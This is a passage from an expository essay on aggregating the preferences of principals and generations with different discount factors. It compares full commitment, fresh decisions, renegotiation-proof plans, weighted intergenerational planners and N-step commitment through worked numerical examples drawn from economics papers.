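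The algorithm runs in polynomial time if no two discount factors are too close together. More precisely, 1 ÷ (ratio − 1) for neighbouring factors must be bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. When two factors are almost equal, the patient principal's relative weight grows slowly, so the agent has to look many steps ahead before departures stop being worthwhile. In one constructed example, factors of about 0.5263 and 0.5238 require 762 steps, and factors of about 0.50251 and 0.50249 require 120,324. The algorithm is still correct in such cases, but slow. Bahmani and colleagues point out that people usually round discount factors or pick them from a short list, which keeps them far enough apart.

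They also timed the method on randomly generated problems, using an ordinary desktop computer. With two principals, the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, up to 2,000. They also tested six principals with up to 100,000 states, but those timings leave out the first stage, which takes most of the time in large problems. With 30 states, the time grew steadily as the number of principals rose from 2 to 101. With two principals and 30 states, it fell from about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other to about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other. Two citizens with annual discount factors of 0.97 and 0.96 have a ratio of only 1.01, far below any in that last test, although the test with 101 principals did include neighbouring discount factors that close. These results suggest that computing power need not be an obstacle to full commitment, at least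 when someone has already written the problem down as a list of states and rewards.

### Who pays for the expansion

The hotel's total of 14.11 is a valuation made in the first year. If each year is a new generation, whose own Alice and Bob have the same tastes as the originals, each generation can also value full commitment from its own date.

| Generation | Full commitment | Fresh decisions |
|---|---|---|
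| First year | 14.11 | 13.50 |
| Second year | 14.00 | 13.50 |
| Third year | 13.00 | 13.50 |
| Every later year | 27.00 | 13.50 |

The third generation pays for the expansion and ends up worse off than if the agent had decided afresh every year. Every later generation inherits a bigger hotel. Full commitment is therefore not better for everybody, unlike in the work-and-play example. Because time invariance is lost, which generation makes the sacrifice depends only on when the agent started. An identical agent that started a year later, in an identical hotel, would expand a year later.

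### The drift towards the most patient

Multiplying each weight by its own discount factor at every step moves influence towards whoever discounts least. In the work-and-play example, work's weight relative to play's grows by a factor of 1.8 a day and passes a million to one after 24 days. Smaller differences take longer but have the same effect. With annual factors of 0.97 and 0.96, the more patient citizen counts for 2.8 times as much as the other after a century and about 180 times as much after five centuries, and the ratio keeps growing without limit. The first stage of Bahmani and colleagues' algorithm reflects this, because in the long run the agent follows the most patient principal's favourite strategy and uses the other principals' preferences only to break ties.

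When people consume separately, this drift eventually leaves the less patient with almost nothing. In Alcalá's model with logarithmic utility, each person's share of consumption equals his or her weight. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the less patient person's share falls from 50% to 36%, 24% and 15% in the first three steps, and keeps falling towards zero.

Economists have long known of this tendency. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that in a society of people who differ in patience, the most patient would end up owning all the capital and everyone else would live at subsistence level. Pakhnin describes two later versions. Bewley (1982) assumed complete financial markets, in which the impatient borrow against their wealth to consume more early on, and repaying the loans eventually drives their consumption to zero. Becker (1980) assumed nobody can borrow. The most patient still end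 up with all the capital, but the others always consume at least part of their wages. Pakhnin finds the result for efficient plans hard to accept, since even a tiny difference in patience leads to completely different fates.

One could reply that the impatient get what they wanted, because they consumed more in the early years, which they valued most. This is reasonable if the same people live throughout, but much weaker if a new generation lives at each date, because the impatient people who go without at the end are not the ones who consumed more at the start.

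### First-period dictatorship

Full commitment also gives no weight to preferences that nobody held at the start. Alcalá calls the update rule "quite relentless" because it multiplies weights, so a weight of zero stays at zero. In Pitis's variant of the work-and-play example, people gradually come to want one day of play in every ten. This preference has no weight on the first day, so it never gains any. The committed agent plays once and works for ever. Once tastes have fully changed, people value that course at 3.00 but would value playing every tenth day at about 3.31.

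This is called a first-period dictatorship, meaning that the first generation's preferences determine all later choices. Pitis remarks that, in a sense, dynamic consistency means just this. Tomorrow's ranking has to agree with today's, and the next day's with tomorrow's, so every later ranking has to agree with the first.

Ferejohn and Page (1978), in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, reached a similar result while looking for axioms that might express fairness between generations. They combined Koopmans's stationarity with the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining many people's rankings into one, and concluded that the first generation must be a dictator. A later paper, *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, proves a more negative result: no rule that meets Arrow's conditions satisfies stationarity as Ferejohn and Page defined it. Some rules do satisfy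 a modified definition, but they all give the generations priority in chronological order. The second generation's preferences count only where the first is indifferent, and the third's only where the first two are.

Arrow's conditions use only people's rankings and ignore how strongly they prefer one thing to another. An agent that adds up values instead could give later generations some weight in the original plan. Pitis doubts that this helps much over an infinite future. The weights must have a finite total, so beyond some date all the remaining generations together count for almost nothing, and a finite run of early generations decides everything. He considers this "finite prefix dictatorship" hardly better than dictatorship by the first generation.

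Although Pitis proves that a perfectly consistent agent is possible and shows how to build one, he doesn't recommend it for long horizons. He argues that preferences change and that "our current generation should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors". This assumes that people in the past have no strong claim on how their successors live, which some philosophers dispute. The argument has much less force over short horizons, when the principals are still the same people and want the same things, as with the procrastinator, who would do well to stick to the first day's plan.

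## Letting each generation decide afresh

Under full commitment, the hotel's third generation pays for the expansion only because the agent started two years earlier. An agent that decides afresh applies the same rule to every generation, so no generation has more authority because of its date. Deciding afresh also lets the living govern themselves, as Thomas Jefferson thought they should. In *Discounting under Disagreement*, Heal and Millner (2013) ask why preferences held at the start should receive special treatment at every later date. According to Pakhnin, they conclude in a later paper that time consistency may be better suited to decisions within a generation, and time invariance to decisions across generations. Later citizens of the oil nation would inherit their plan, unlike the twins Ada and Bertha, who live under one they made themselves.

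Deciding afresh also lets each generation adapt to changing tastes. In the variant of the work-and-play example where people gradually come to want one day of play in ten, Pitis finds that an agent deciding afresh plays for five days and then only every tenth day. The first generation values this course at 2.635, compared with 3.20 for its own best plan, but later generations get the occasional play they want.

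However, the right to decide its own day gives each generation control over only about a sixth of what it cares about. Of the 3.20 that the first generation hopes for, 0.50 comes from its own day. The other 2.70 depends on what the agent does when other generations are in charge, and therefore on how the generations plan around one another.

### Planning without foresight

A naive planner expects its successors to carry out its plan. The procrastinator is naive. It plays each morning because it believes work will start tomorrow, and it ends up with 1.00.

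A government could make the same mistake with its discount rate. Heal and Millner show that a planner who adds up the welfare of people with different discount rates may behave like one person whose rate falls over time. Suppose people have logarithmic utility and their annual rates follow a gamma distribution (a standard family of curves for positive quantities) with a mean and a standard deviation of 2%. Their formula then gives a discount rate of 2% now, 1% in fifty years and 0.67% in a hundred, because the preferences of more patient people count for more as time passes. But this schedule holds only if the planner commits to it for all time. A naive planner announces the same schedule, and fifty years later its successor starts again at 2%.

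Replanning also changes how consumption is divided. In the earlier example with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the committed plan gives the patient person a growing share. A planner who restores equal weights in each period keeps dividing consumption equally, so the patient person never receives the larger share promised under that plan. Heal and Millner find this disturbing because it rewards impatience and penalises patience. Their complaint is convincing if the same two people live throughout, but if new people arrive in each period, an equal split looks fair and nobody has broken a promise to them.

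### Planning with foresight

The economists Robert Strotz (1955) and Robert Pollak (1968) described a more sophisticated planner, who knows that successors will choose for themselves and picks the best course they would actually follow. Pakhnin describes this as a game between the planner's successive selves. Drugeon and Wigniolle (2021) apply the idea to groups in *On Markovian collective choice with heterogeneous quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. They treat the group's planner as a series of incarnations, each with its own objective, who play Markovian strategies, which depend only on the present state.

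In the work-and-play example, foresight makes no difference. The state is the same every day, so today's choice cannot affect what successors do. Whatever they do, playing today adds 0.5 and working adds 0.3. Every generation therefore plays, now correctly expecting its successors to play too, and the result is still 1.00.

Foresight does not help with the hotel either. Every generation waits, because expanding at once is worth 13.00 to the generation in charge and waiting is worth at least 13.50, whether a later generation expands next year, in ten years or never.

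Letting each generation decide afresh helps when one generation can decide for the others and would rather do so than wait too long. Suppose work, once begun, can never stop. The value to the generation in charge then depends on how many days of play come before work starts.

| Days of play before work starts | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 3.18 |
| 3 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 2.91 |
| Never starts | 1.00 |

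A naive planner still never starts, because it always expects to start tomorrow. A sophisticated planner predicts when a successor would start. If that is within three days, it leaves the job to the successor; otherwise it starts work itself. Unless generations choose at random, these decisions are consistent only if exactly one generation in every four is willing to start, so the agent plays for at most three days. This result depends on work being irreversible, so that the generation that starts it binds all later ones.

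A group can also decide afresh by voting. Pakhnin describes a model by Boylan and colleagues (1996) in which people with different discount factors share one stream of consumption. In each period, two candidates who care only about winning propose how much to consume now, and people vote according to their own long-run interests. For any finite number of periods, the outcome is the plan that the person with the median discount factor would choose alone. Because that person's discount factor is constant, they never want to revise the plan. The group avoids procrastination, but by following one member's discount factor, as one would expect from Jackson and Yariv's theorem. The group keeps to the plan only while the median discount factor stays the same.

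When people consume separately, the game between successive planners can also prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides. In an earlier model by Drugeon and Wigniolle, which Pakhnin summarises, people have the same utility function but differ in patience. A sophisticated planner who weights them equally gives them all the same consumption in every period. Yet people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 could both gain from a small exchange. If the patient person gives up 7 units now for 10 in the next period, the patient person gains 0.9 × 10 − 7 = 2 and the impatient person gains 7 − 0.5 × 10 = 2. They cannot rely on this exchange, because the next planner will divide everything equally again. Heal and Millner object to the game approach on these grounds. They accept it as a description of how people behave but doubt that it is a good guide to what a group should do.

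### Letting successors respond to the past

Under Markovian strategies, a generation cannot respond to what earlier generations did. Suppose instead that each generation works unless an earlier one has played, so that once one generation plays, all later ones do too.

A generation that keeps the rule gets 3.00, while one that breaks it gets 1.00 from play on that day and every later day. The generations would also have reason to carry out the threat, because once everyone else is going to play, a generation that works alone gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80 instead of 1.00. So no generation can gain by departing from the rule on its own, either before or after a breach.

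This arrangement has some attractive features. Every generation still weighs work and play equally and makes its own choice, and the agent only has to remember whether anyone has played. Every generation also gets 3.00, whereas full commitment gives 3.20 to the first and 3.00 to the rest. But the generations could use the same threat to enforce the full-commitment plan instead, by allowing play on the first day only.

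The threat to play for ever after a breach is hard to believe, because every generation would gain if they all agreed to drop it. Each can expect 1.00 if they carry out the threat, and 3.00 if they all forget the breach and go back to work. But a generation that expects forgiveness can play today and leave the work to its successors, which is worth 3.20. Every later generation can reason the same way, so the result is again perpetual play.

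A shorter penalty has a different problem. Suppose a breach leads to three further days of play before work resumes. The generation that broke the rule then faces four days of play before work, worth 2.91, so the penalty is just enough to deter it. (Two further days would not be enough, since three days of play before work are worth 3.06.) The next generation does not want to cancel the penalty, because it values three days of play before work more than starting work at once. But each generation has the same preference on an ordinary day, when nobody has broken the rule. The generation in charge would therefore gain by declaring a penalty for a breach that never happened, and none of its successors would lose.

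Someone could build the penalty into the agent so that no generation could cancel it. The threat would then be credible, but the agent's builders would be binding every later generation, which they could do just as well by building in the work directly.

### Plans that need everyone's consent to change

In game theory, an arrangement is renegotiation-proof if the players would never all agree to replace it partway through. The threat of perpetual play is not renegotiation-proof. Heal and Millner use the term for a simpler arrangement, a contract without threats among people who are alive at the same time.

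In their model, a group shares a productive resource, such as capital or a natural stock, and a planner decides how much to consume in each period and how to divide it. Each person has a constant discount rate. Heal and Millner regard this rate as an ethical judgement that others may dispute but that, like a preference for whisky over wine, cannot be incorrect. The planner chooses the plan that maximises the weighted sum of everyone's welfare, counted from the first date.

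A planner who came back later with the original weights would want to change this plan, so it is not time consistent. But the plan is stable if every change requires unanimous consent. Suppose a later revision would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The planner could have included it in the original plan, and everyone would have ranked it the same way then, because each person is individually time consistent. The original plan would therefore not have been the best one, which contradicts the assumption that it was.

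With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, restoring equal shares in the second period would reduce the patient person's share from 64% to 50%, so the patient person would refuse. Heal and Millner explain that time consistency doesn't depend on what anyone was promised, while renegotiation-proofness requires comparing each proposed change with the original contract, because the people who would lose by the change remember what the contract gave them.

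Heal and Millner assume that people have separate shares, and they contrast their model with Li and Löfgren's earlier one, in which consumption is a public good. But Heal and Millner's proof also works without separate shares, because it requires only that the plan be efficient and that each person's ranking of the remaining options stay the same over time. Alice and Bob, for example, receive identical payments from the hotel. In the third year, an agent that weighted them equally would prefer to delay the expansion again. That would reduce Alice's value from 11.00 to 10.33, so she would refuse, and the expansion would go ahead.

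The argument is harder to extend to successive generations, because only living people can refuse. In the work-and-play example, each generation is one decision-maker who cares about both objectives. The second generation gains 0.20 by playing, and the first generation, which would have objected, is no longer alive.

Suppose instead that each generation has a patient and an impatient member, who inherit their parents' discount factors and tastes. The patient child would then object whenever the patient parent would have, and the proof still works. But the children never agreed to the plan, so it is unclear why either of them should be able to veto changes to it. The starting plan also matters a great deal. No efficient plan can be changed by unanimous consent, even one that gives almost everything to one person, so the lack of such consent is no evidence that a plan is fair.

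### How people choose for groups in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked 60 people to act as social planners. Each participant made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three. The experiment took place in six sessions at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Jackson and Yariv used blue, red and grey tokens to stand for three successive dates, so nobody had to wait for money. They gave each member of the group a discount factor. For a member with a factor of 0.9, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one 0.9 cents and a grey one 0.81 cents. In the main sessions, participants saw only the resulting payments. In additional sessions, they saw the tokens and discount factors, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions. After each round, the computer paired participants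 at random and paid each of them as a member of the group for which the other had chosen, so a participant's choice affected only the other's earnings. Participants earned an average of $39 plus a $5 fee.

Several pairs of choices offered the same options with and without a delay. In one pair, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 in every case.

| Option | Member with 0.2 | Member with 0.9 | Third member | Total |
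|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 blue tokens | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 red tokens | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 red tokens | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 grey tokens | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

Someone who adds up the payments chooses the 105 blue tokens over the 160 red ones. When both options are delayed by one date, the same person chooses the larger, later amount. This is present bias, and more than a third of the participants chose this way. Across all such pairs, Jackson and Yariv classified three quarters of the participants as present-biased. Only one person, or under 2%, was time consistent. The rest showed the opposite bias or a mixture.

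Jackson and Yariv also estimated how participants weighed the total payment against equality. They scored each option as a × (total payment) − (1 − a) × (standard deviation of the payments), where a lower value of a means a stronger dislike of inequality. The value of a that best fitted all the participants' choices together was 0.75. Just under a third of the participants chose as if only the total mattered. The others also gave some weight to equality, though most gave it little.

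The participants' own impatience cannot explain these results, since they neither waited for money nor chose their own payments. The pattern seems to come from how they combined other people's interests. Their choices violated stationarity, like those of Constantine and Patience. But they made both choices in each pair in the same session, so the experiment did not test whether they would have gone back on a plan when the later date arrived.

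The participants were also choosing for other people in the same room, not for successors. Their choices are evidence of how people balance a group's interests, but they don't show that an agent ought to balance them that way. The procrastinator also adds up both objectives every morning, and perpetual play would be no better if most people did the same.

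## One fixed ranking that counts every generation

When each generation decides afresh in the work-and-play example, it plays on its own day and hopes its successors will work, but they ignore that hope. A planner could take it into account by adding up every generation's valuations, with a fixed weight for each generation, and following the plan with the highest total. The planner then has a single ranking of complete plans, and so has no reason to change course later. Pitis compares this planner to a first-period dictator who is a benevolent third party and acts on everyone's preferences instead of personal ones.

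### Three days of play

Generation s means the people in charge on day s, counting from day 0. Suppose the planner gives generation s a weight of 0.95 to the power s, so each generation counts for 5% less than the one before.

A generation has no view about days before its own, so what the agent does on day 2 matters only to generations 0, 1 and 2. Generation 0 values play on that day at 0.125 and work at 0.243. Generation 1 values them at 0.25 and 0.27, and generation 2 at 0.5 and 0.3. The weighted totals are:

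- play: 0.125 + 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.9025 × 0.5 = 0.814
- work: 0.243 + 0.95 × 0.27 + 0.9025 × 0.3 = 0.770

The planner therefore plays on day 2. The same calculation for the first five days gives:

| Day | Play | Work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | Play |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.555 | Play |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.770 | Play |
| 3 | 0.836 | 0.950 | Work |
| 4 | 0.825 | 1.100 | Work |

Work remains more valuable than play on every later day, so the planner plays three times and then works forever. The next table shows how each generation values this plan and two of the alternatives, counting from its own day.

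| Generation | Full commitment | One ranking | Fresh decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 3.06 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.18 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 1.00 |
| Every later one | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Compared with full commitment, generation 0 loses 0.14, generations 1 and 2 gain 0.18 and 0.20, and no other generation is affected. The planner's choice depends little on the exact weights. If each generation's weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, the planner plays three times for any fraction above about 0.82 and twice for any fraction between 0.10 and 0.82. Even with equal weights, the planner would not play a fourth day.

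### The dead keep their vote

On day 3, generation 3 would rather play, by 0.5 to 0.3. The planner works because past generations 0, 1 and 2 all wanted work on that day, and their combined preference is stronger. If the planner counted only present and future generations, only generation 3 would have a preference about day 3, and the planner would play. The same would happen each day, resulting again in perpetual play. In this example, counting future generations doesn't affect today's choice, so the planner avoids procrastination only because it continues to count past ones.

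The ranking must also keep measuring each generation's valuation from that generation's own date. *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes* (Calvo and Obstfeld, 1988) makes a similar point about overlapping lives. Suppose Ann is born today and Ben tomorrow, both have a discount factor of 0.9, and the planner weights their lifetimes equally. Today, the planner counts Ann's consumption tomorrow at 0.9 and Ben's at 1. If the planner restarts Ann's discounting tomorrow, both count at 1, and the planner wants to move consumption from Ben to Ann. Discounting each person's utility back to their birth keeps the ratio at 0.9 to 1 and avoids this change of plan.

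Calvo and Obstfeld split the problem for one such planner into choosing total consumption at each date and dividing it among those alive. They also warn that a government with a consistent ranking may still be unable to stick to its plan if it lacks the right taxes, for instance if it must levy the same lump sum on everyone alive.

Some economists (Feng and Ke name Hammond, Mirrlees and Boadway) would leave people's concern for later generations out of the sum. Each day would then count only for the generation living that day, which prefers play, so the planner would choose play every day. The case for work in this example therefore depends entirely on what earlier generations want for later ones.

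### Agreement across generations

Feng and Ke arrive at a planner who counts every generation by limiting which shared preferences the planner must follow. Under what they call current-generation Pareto, the planner must follow any preference that everyone in the present generation shares. If these people are all willing to ruin the environment for their own consumption, the planner has to let them. Intergenerational Pareto is a weaker requirement that binds the planner only when everyone in the present and all future generations shares a preference, so it allows the planner to protect the environment.

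The weaker requirement removes the obstacle that Jackson and Yariv found. In the earlier example, two people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 both wanted a change of +47 units today, −140 tomorrow and +100 the day after, and a planner with a factor of 0.7 refused it. Tomorrow's pair have the same two factors but don't count the 47 units, which arrive before tomorrow. They value the change at −140 + 50 = −90 and −140 + 90 = −50. Both oppose it, so the planner's refusal no longer violates a unanimous preference.

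Feng and Ke show that intergenerational Pareto amounts to ranking plans by a weighted sum of the valuations of all present and future people. They also require every weight to be positive and the planner to have constant tastes and a constant discount factor. Their planner therefore has all three time properties.

Suppose the planner wants a constant discount factor of 0.95 and the two people in each generation have the same tastes. The present pair's discount factors, weighted equally, average 0.70 for tomorrow and 0.53 for the day after. The planner needs 0.95 and 0.9025, and can make up the difference by giving weight to later pairs.

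| Pair and weight | Today | Tomorrow | Day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pair, 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Tomorrow's pair, 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| The next pair, 0.1975 | 0 | 0 | 0.1975 |
| Total | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |

Tomorrow, the planner drops today's pair and reassigns the weights, giving 1 to the pair then present. The totals are again 1, 0.95 and 0.9025, so the planner's ranking of the remaining plans does not change. Unlike the planner who played three times, this one can ignore people who have died and still be consistent.

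But constant tastes have a drawback in the work-and-play example. Suppose we treat the two objectives as two families, one that cares only for play and one that cares only for work. A planner who weights their tastes equally compares 0.5 for play with 0.3 for work every day, and so plays for ever, whatever the discount factor. To keep a factor of 0.95, the planner has to give future members of the play family nine times as much weight as future members of the work family. The planner would work every day only if the work family's tastes had more than five eighths of the total weight.

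Perpetual play doesn't violate intergenerational Pareto, since the play family values it at 1.00 and perpetual work at 0. It looks like a failure only when each day's decision-maker cares about both objectives, because then every generation would prefer perpetual work.

### How patient the planner must be

Feng and Ke took up an idea that others, including Caplin and Leahy (2004), had developed for societies with one person in each generation. If each person has a discount factor of 0.9, today's person values a unit tomorrow at 0.9, while tomorrow's person values it at 1 and places no value on a unit today. A planner who gives tomorrow's person any weight must therefore be more patient than today's person.

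When each generation has several people, the planner has to be more patient than some of them, and which ones depends on their tastes. If everyone has the same tastes, each person's discount factor is constant and the future is finite, the planner's discount factor need only exceed the lowest individual one. If nobody's tastes can be expressed as a combination of the others', the planner's factor must exceed the highest individual one.

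The proof for different tastes is short. Suppose the planner gives person i's tastes a weight of λ today. Person i, whose discount factor is γ, then contributes λγ to the weight on those tastes tomorrow. A planner with a discount factor of γΣ needs the total to be λγΣ, so person i's child has to supply the rest:

weight of the child = λ × (γΣ − γ)

Nobody else can supply it, because nobody else's tastes can replace person i's. The child's weight must be positive, so the planner's factor γΣ must be greater than every person's factor γ. A planner with a factor of 0.8, for example, would have to give the work family's children a negative weight.

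A long future makes the condition stricter even when tastes are the same. If someone with a discount factor of 0.9 has 1% of the weight today, their share alone gives consumption 40 steps ahead more weight than a planner with a factor of 0.8 is supposed to give it. Over a short horizon, the planner can avoid this by making the patient person's weight small enough, but over an infinite horizon no positive weight is small enough. The horizon also matters for people whose discount factors change with delay, because Feng and Ke state the condition in terms of each person's long-run factor.

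Feng and Ke take this to support a discount rate near zero, like the one in the 2007 Stern Review on the economics of climate change. The support is weaker than it looks. One citizen with a factor of 0.999 among millions with 0.95 raises the threshold to 0.999, however little weight the planner gives that citizen's tastes. It is hard to see why someone who barely counts should determine how patient the whole society must be. A tiny change in people's tastes can also move the threshold from the lowest individual factor to the highest.

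A planner could avoid this by leaving some people out. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Supplement to "Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto"*, allow the planner to give positive weight only to a chosen set of people, as long as those counted in each generation have the same range of tastes. The planner then only needs to be more patient than everyone in the set. The planner could also leave out the sociopath in Pitis's example, but someone would have to decide whom to exclude.

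The supplement also covers people who care about consumption before their time. If they discount the past and the future by the same factor, and the highest such factor is 0.9, the planner can start with any constant factor between 0.9 and 1.11. But nobody can change the past, so people's choices provide no evidence of how much they care about it.

### Averages, guilt and envy

Billot and Qu, in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, reject the idea that society should be more patient than all its members. They object that this idea relies on a planner who discounts differently from the people the planner represents, and they doubt that combining those people's preferences can justify such a planner.

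They begin by asking whether unanimity always deserves respect. In their example, Ana and Bob are deciding whether to have a child. With equal weights on their tastes, the numbers are:

| | Small child | Grown child | Discount factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.96 | −2.00 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| Bob | −1.90 | 18.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.03 | 8.00 | any | positive |

Neither Ana nor Bob wants a child, but the average of their values is positive for both stages, so a household that combined their tastes would have the child whatever its discount factor. Billot and Qu call this agreement spurious. If Ana used Bob's discount factor, she would want the child, since her total would be 1.96 − 0.20 = 1.76. Billot and Qu propose that society follow a unanimous preference only if it still holds after every such exchange of discount factors, a condition close to that of Hayashi and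 Lombardi.

Billot and Qu require this only for plans that are identical after the second period, and they add stationarity. Society's discount factor must then be a weighted average of its members' factors, and its tastes a weighted average of their tastes, possibly with different weights. If the members' factors are 0.5 and 0.9, society may use 0.7. The change of +47, −140 and +100 units doesn't rule this out, because it extends over three periods and so their condition doesn't apply to it.

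This restriction allows a moderate discount factor, but it lets society refuse changes that everybody wants. The story of Ana and Bob is a weak argument for overruling people, because if neither parent wants a child, it seems odd to tell them that their household does. Overruling people is more plausible when an impatient majority agrees on something that will harm people who have no say.

Mononen (2024), in *Dynamically Consistent Intergenerational Welfare*, weakens unanimity further. Each generation has a single number for its utility, and the planner must prefer one stream of utilities to another if no generation is worse off and at least one is better off. Generations have no other say about the future. Under further conditions, including dynamic consistency and utilities that the planner can compare across generations, the value of a stream from generation t onwards is

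Vₜ = xₜ + d × (Vₜ₊₁ − xₜ)

where xₜ is the generation's own utility and Vₜ₊₁ is the value of everything that follows. The discount factor d may differ according to whether later generations are worse off than this one, which Mononen calls guilt, or better off, which he calls envy.

If the rule is stationary, the planner has two discount factors and either always values a stream by the factor that gives it the lower value (pessimistic) or always by the one that gives it the higher value (optimistic). Suppose the factors are 0.5 and 0.9 and the planner is pessimistic. A stream that gives 1 to the present generation and 0 to all later ones is worth 0.1, and a stream that gives 0 to the present generation and 1 to all later ones is worth 0.5. With a single factor of 0.7, they would be worth 0.3 and 0.7. The pessimistic rule therefore penalizes inequality in both directions, which an ordinary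 weighted sum cannot do. Mononen leaves open how the two factors should relate to individuals' own discount factors, which a planner serving actual principals would need to know.

### An endless line of generations

A weighted sum is harder to defend if the generations never end. In *Utilitarianism and social discounting with countably many generations*, Feng, Ke and McMillan (2022) show that the Pareto condition is still equivalent to a weighted sum over infinitely many generations, under some additional assumptions. The weights are unique, but their total must be finite.

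The weights 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on add up to 20, and the first 90 generations have 99% of that total. In the work-and-play example, every generation's valuation is between 0.80 and 3.20. A plan that is ahead by 0.0435 over the first 137 generations (the margin by which three days of play beat two) therefore stays ahead whatever happens to later generations. This is the finite-prefix dictatorship that Pitis objects to.

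The objection depends heavily on the weights and the number of generations. If each generation counts for 0.1% less than the one before, the first 4,600 or so together hold 99% of the total weight. If the number of generations is finite, the planner can weight them all equally. The later generations in the example may also have no complaint, since each gets 3.00, the same as under full commitment.

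One could try to justify the declining weights with Mogensen's argument that people may care more about those nearer to them in time, for reasons of partiality between generations. But these reasons depend on who is acting. They might let generation 0 favour its children over its distant descendants, but they would equally let generation 100 favour its own children. A fixed ranking still counts generation 100 for less than generation 0 when day 100 arrives. If the planner instead restarted the weights with each new generation and stopped counting past ones, it would go back to playing every day.

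Equal weights raise a different problem. When there are infinitely many generations, treating them equally conflicts with strong Pareto. Pitis cites Lauwers (1998) and Chichilnisky (1996) for this conflict. Suppose every odd-numbered generation has a utility of 1 and every even-numbered one has 0, and then raise one even-numbered generation to 1. By strong Pareto, the new stream of utilities is better. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we can turn one into the other by rearranging which generation gets which utility. A planner who treats all generations equally must therefore rank the two streams the same.

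A weaker equality condition requires indifference only when finitely many generations change places. This condition is compatible with strong Pareto, but *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* explains that no numerical measure of social welfare can satisfy both. The planner can still compare two plans that are identical from some generation onward by adding up the differences before that point. In the work-and-play example, playing once before working adds 0.20 to the total relative to perpetual work, playing twice adds 0.38, three times 0.44 and four times 0.35. This impartial planner therefore also plays three times. However, the method cannot rank many other pairs of streams.

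Chichilnisky's compromise gives weight both to finite groups of early generations and to averages over infinitely many. One version adds a discounted sum to a term for the long-run average. Early generations cannot determine the whole ranking, because no finite number of them affects the average, and the distant future cannot either, because the discounted sum still counts. But this criterion can leave the planner with no best plan. Suppose a policy benefits each generation that uses it but has to stop eventually for the long-run average to be high. Continuing for one more generation raises the discounted sum and leaves the average unchanged, so stopping later is always better, but never stopping may be worst of all. The planner then has the procrastinator's problem again. Mononen rules out this kind of criterion with a continuity condition that gives no weight to the limit of a utility stream.

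Pitis also considers ignoring time altogether. His equation 6 scores a policy by the average valuation in the states that the agent visits in the long run:

score of a policy = sum over states of (share of time in the state × value of the policy from that state)

The work-and-play example has only one state, so a policy's score is its value in that state. The best policy that needs no memory is therefore to work every day, which scores 3.00.

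But perpetual work violates the Pareto principle. If the agent plays on day 0 and works from then on, generation 0 gets 3.20 instead of 3.00 and everyone else still gets 3.00. Three days of play also harm nobody, since generations 0, 1 and 2 all get more than 3.00, but a fourth would reduce generation 0's value to 2.91. Allowing policies that count the days would not by itself fix equation 6, because any finite number of play days leaves the long-run average at 3.00, so all these plans would get the same score. Pitis designed historical discounting partly to match this average in the long run while still playing on the first day.

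### Preferences that do not exist yet

So far, the planner has added up valuations as if it knew them all. Feng and Ke can do this because, in their model, children inherit their parents' tastes and discounting. Their supplement shows that if discount factors change from one generation to the next, the planner must be more patient than the most patient person in any generation. That person may not be born for centuries, so nobody can observe their discount factor today.

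Changing tastes cause a more basic difficulty. Suppose each generation is a single person, and the second generation's tastes differ from the first's. Only the first generation cares about the first period, so the planner must use its tastes there. Both generations care about the second period, so the planner must combine their tastes there. The planner's tastes therefore cannot be the same in both periods, and Feng and Ke conclude that a planner with constant tastes cannot give everyone a positive weight. They offer two remedies. The planner's tastes may vary with the date, or we can assume that parents value their children's consumption exactly as the children will. The second remedy makes a generous assumption about parents, since it requires them to know what their children will want.

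In Pitis's variant, people gradually come to want one day of play in ten. A planner who expected tastes to stay the same would play three times and then schedule work forever, which later generations would value at 3.00. A planner who forecast the change accurately would eventually schedule play every tenth day. That plan is worth about 3.31 to a generation that plays on its own day and about 3.12 to one that must wait nine days to play.

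The planner could fix the weights in advance and fill in each generation's preferences when they become known. It would then revise its plans only in response to new information, which is not inconsistent. It would still have to put different generations' preferences on a common scale. Feng and Ke do this by choosing one outcome that everyone values at 1 and another that everyone values at 0, but people with very different tastes may not agree on any such pair. Waiting for information also doesn't help with decisions the agent cannot reverse. When it expands the hotel, it has to guess what later owners will want, and growing up with a larger hotel may change what they want.

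## N-step commitment: binding successors for a limited time

A planner who ranks all generations at once has to guess what unborn people will want. N-step commitment shortens the period this guess must cover. The agent works out the best plan for the generation in charge and follows it for N steps, updating the weights as it would under full commitment. It then resets the weights to their starting values, takes up the preferences of the generation now in charge, and plans again. Pitis points out that this amounts to treating each block of N steps as one long generation with a first-period dictator.

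If N is 1, the agent makes a new decision every day, and if N is infinite, it follows the first generation's plan forever. For values in between, the agent in the work-and-play example plays on the first day of each N-day block and works on the rest. With ten-day blocks, work counts for 1.8 times as much as play on the second day and about 198 times as much on the tenth. On the eleventh day they count equally again, so the agent plays. An agent that foresaw this reset would do the same, because nothing it does in one block affects what the next planner can do.

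### How long a block has to be

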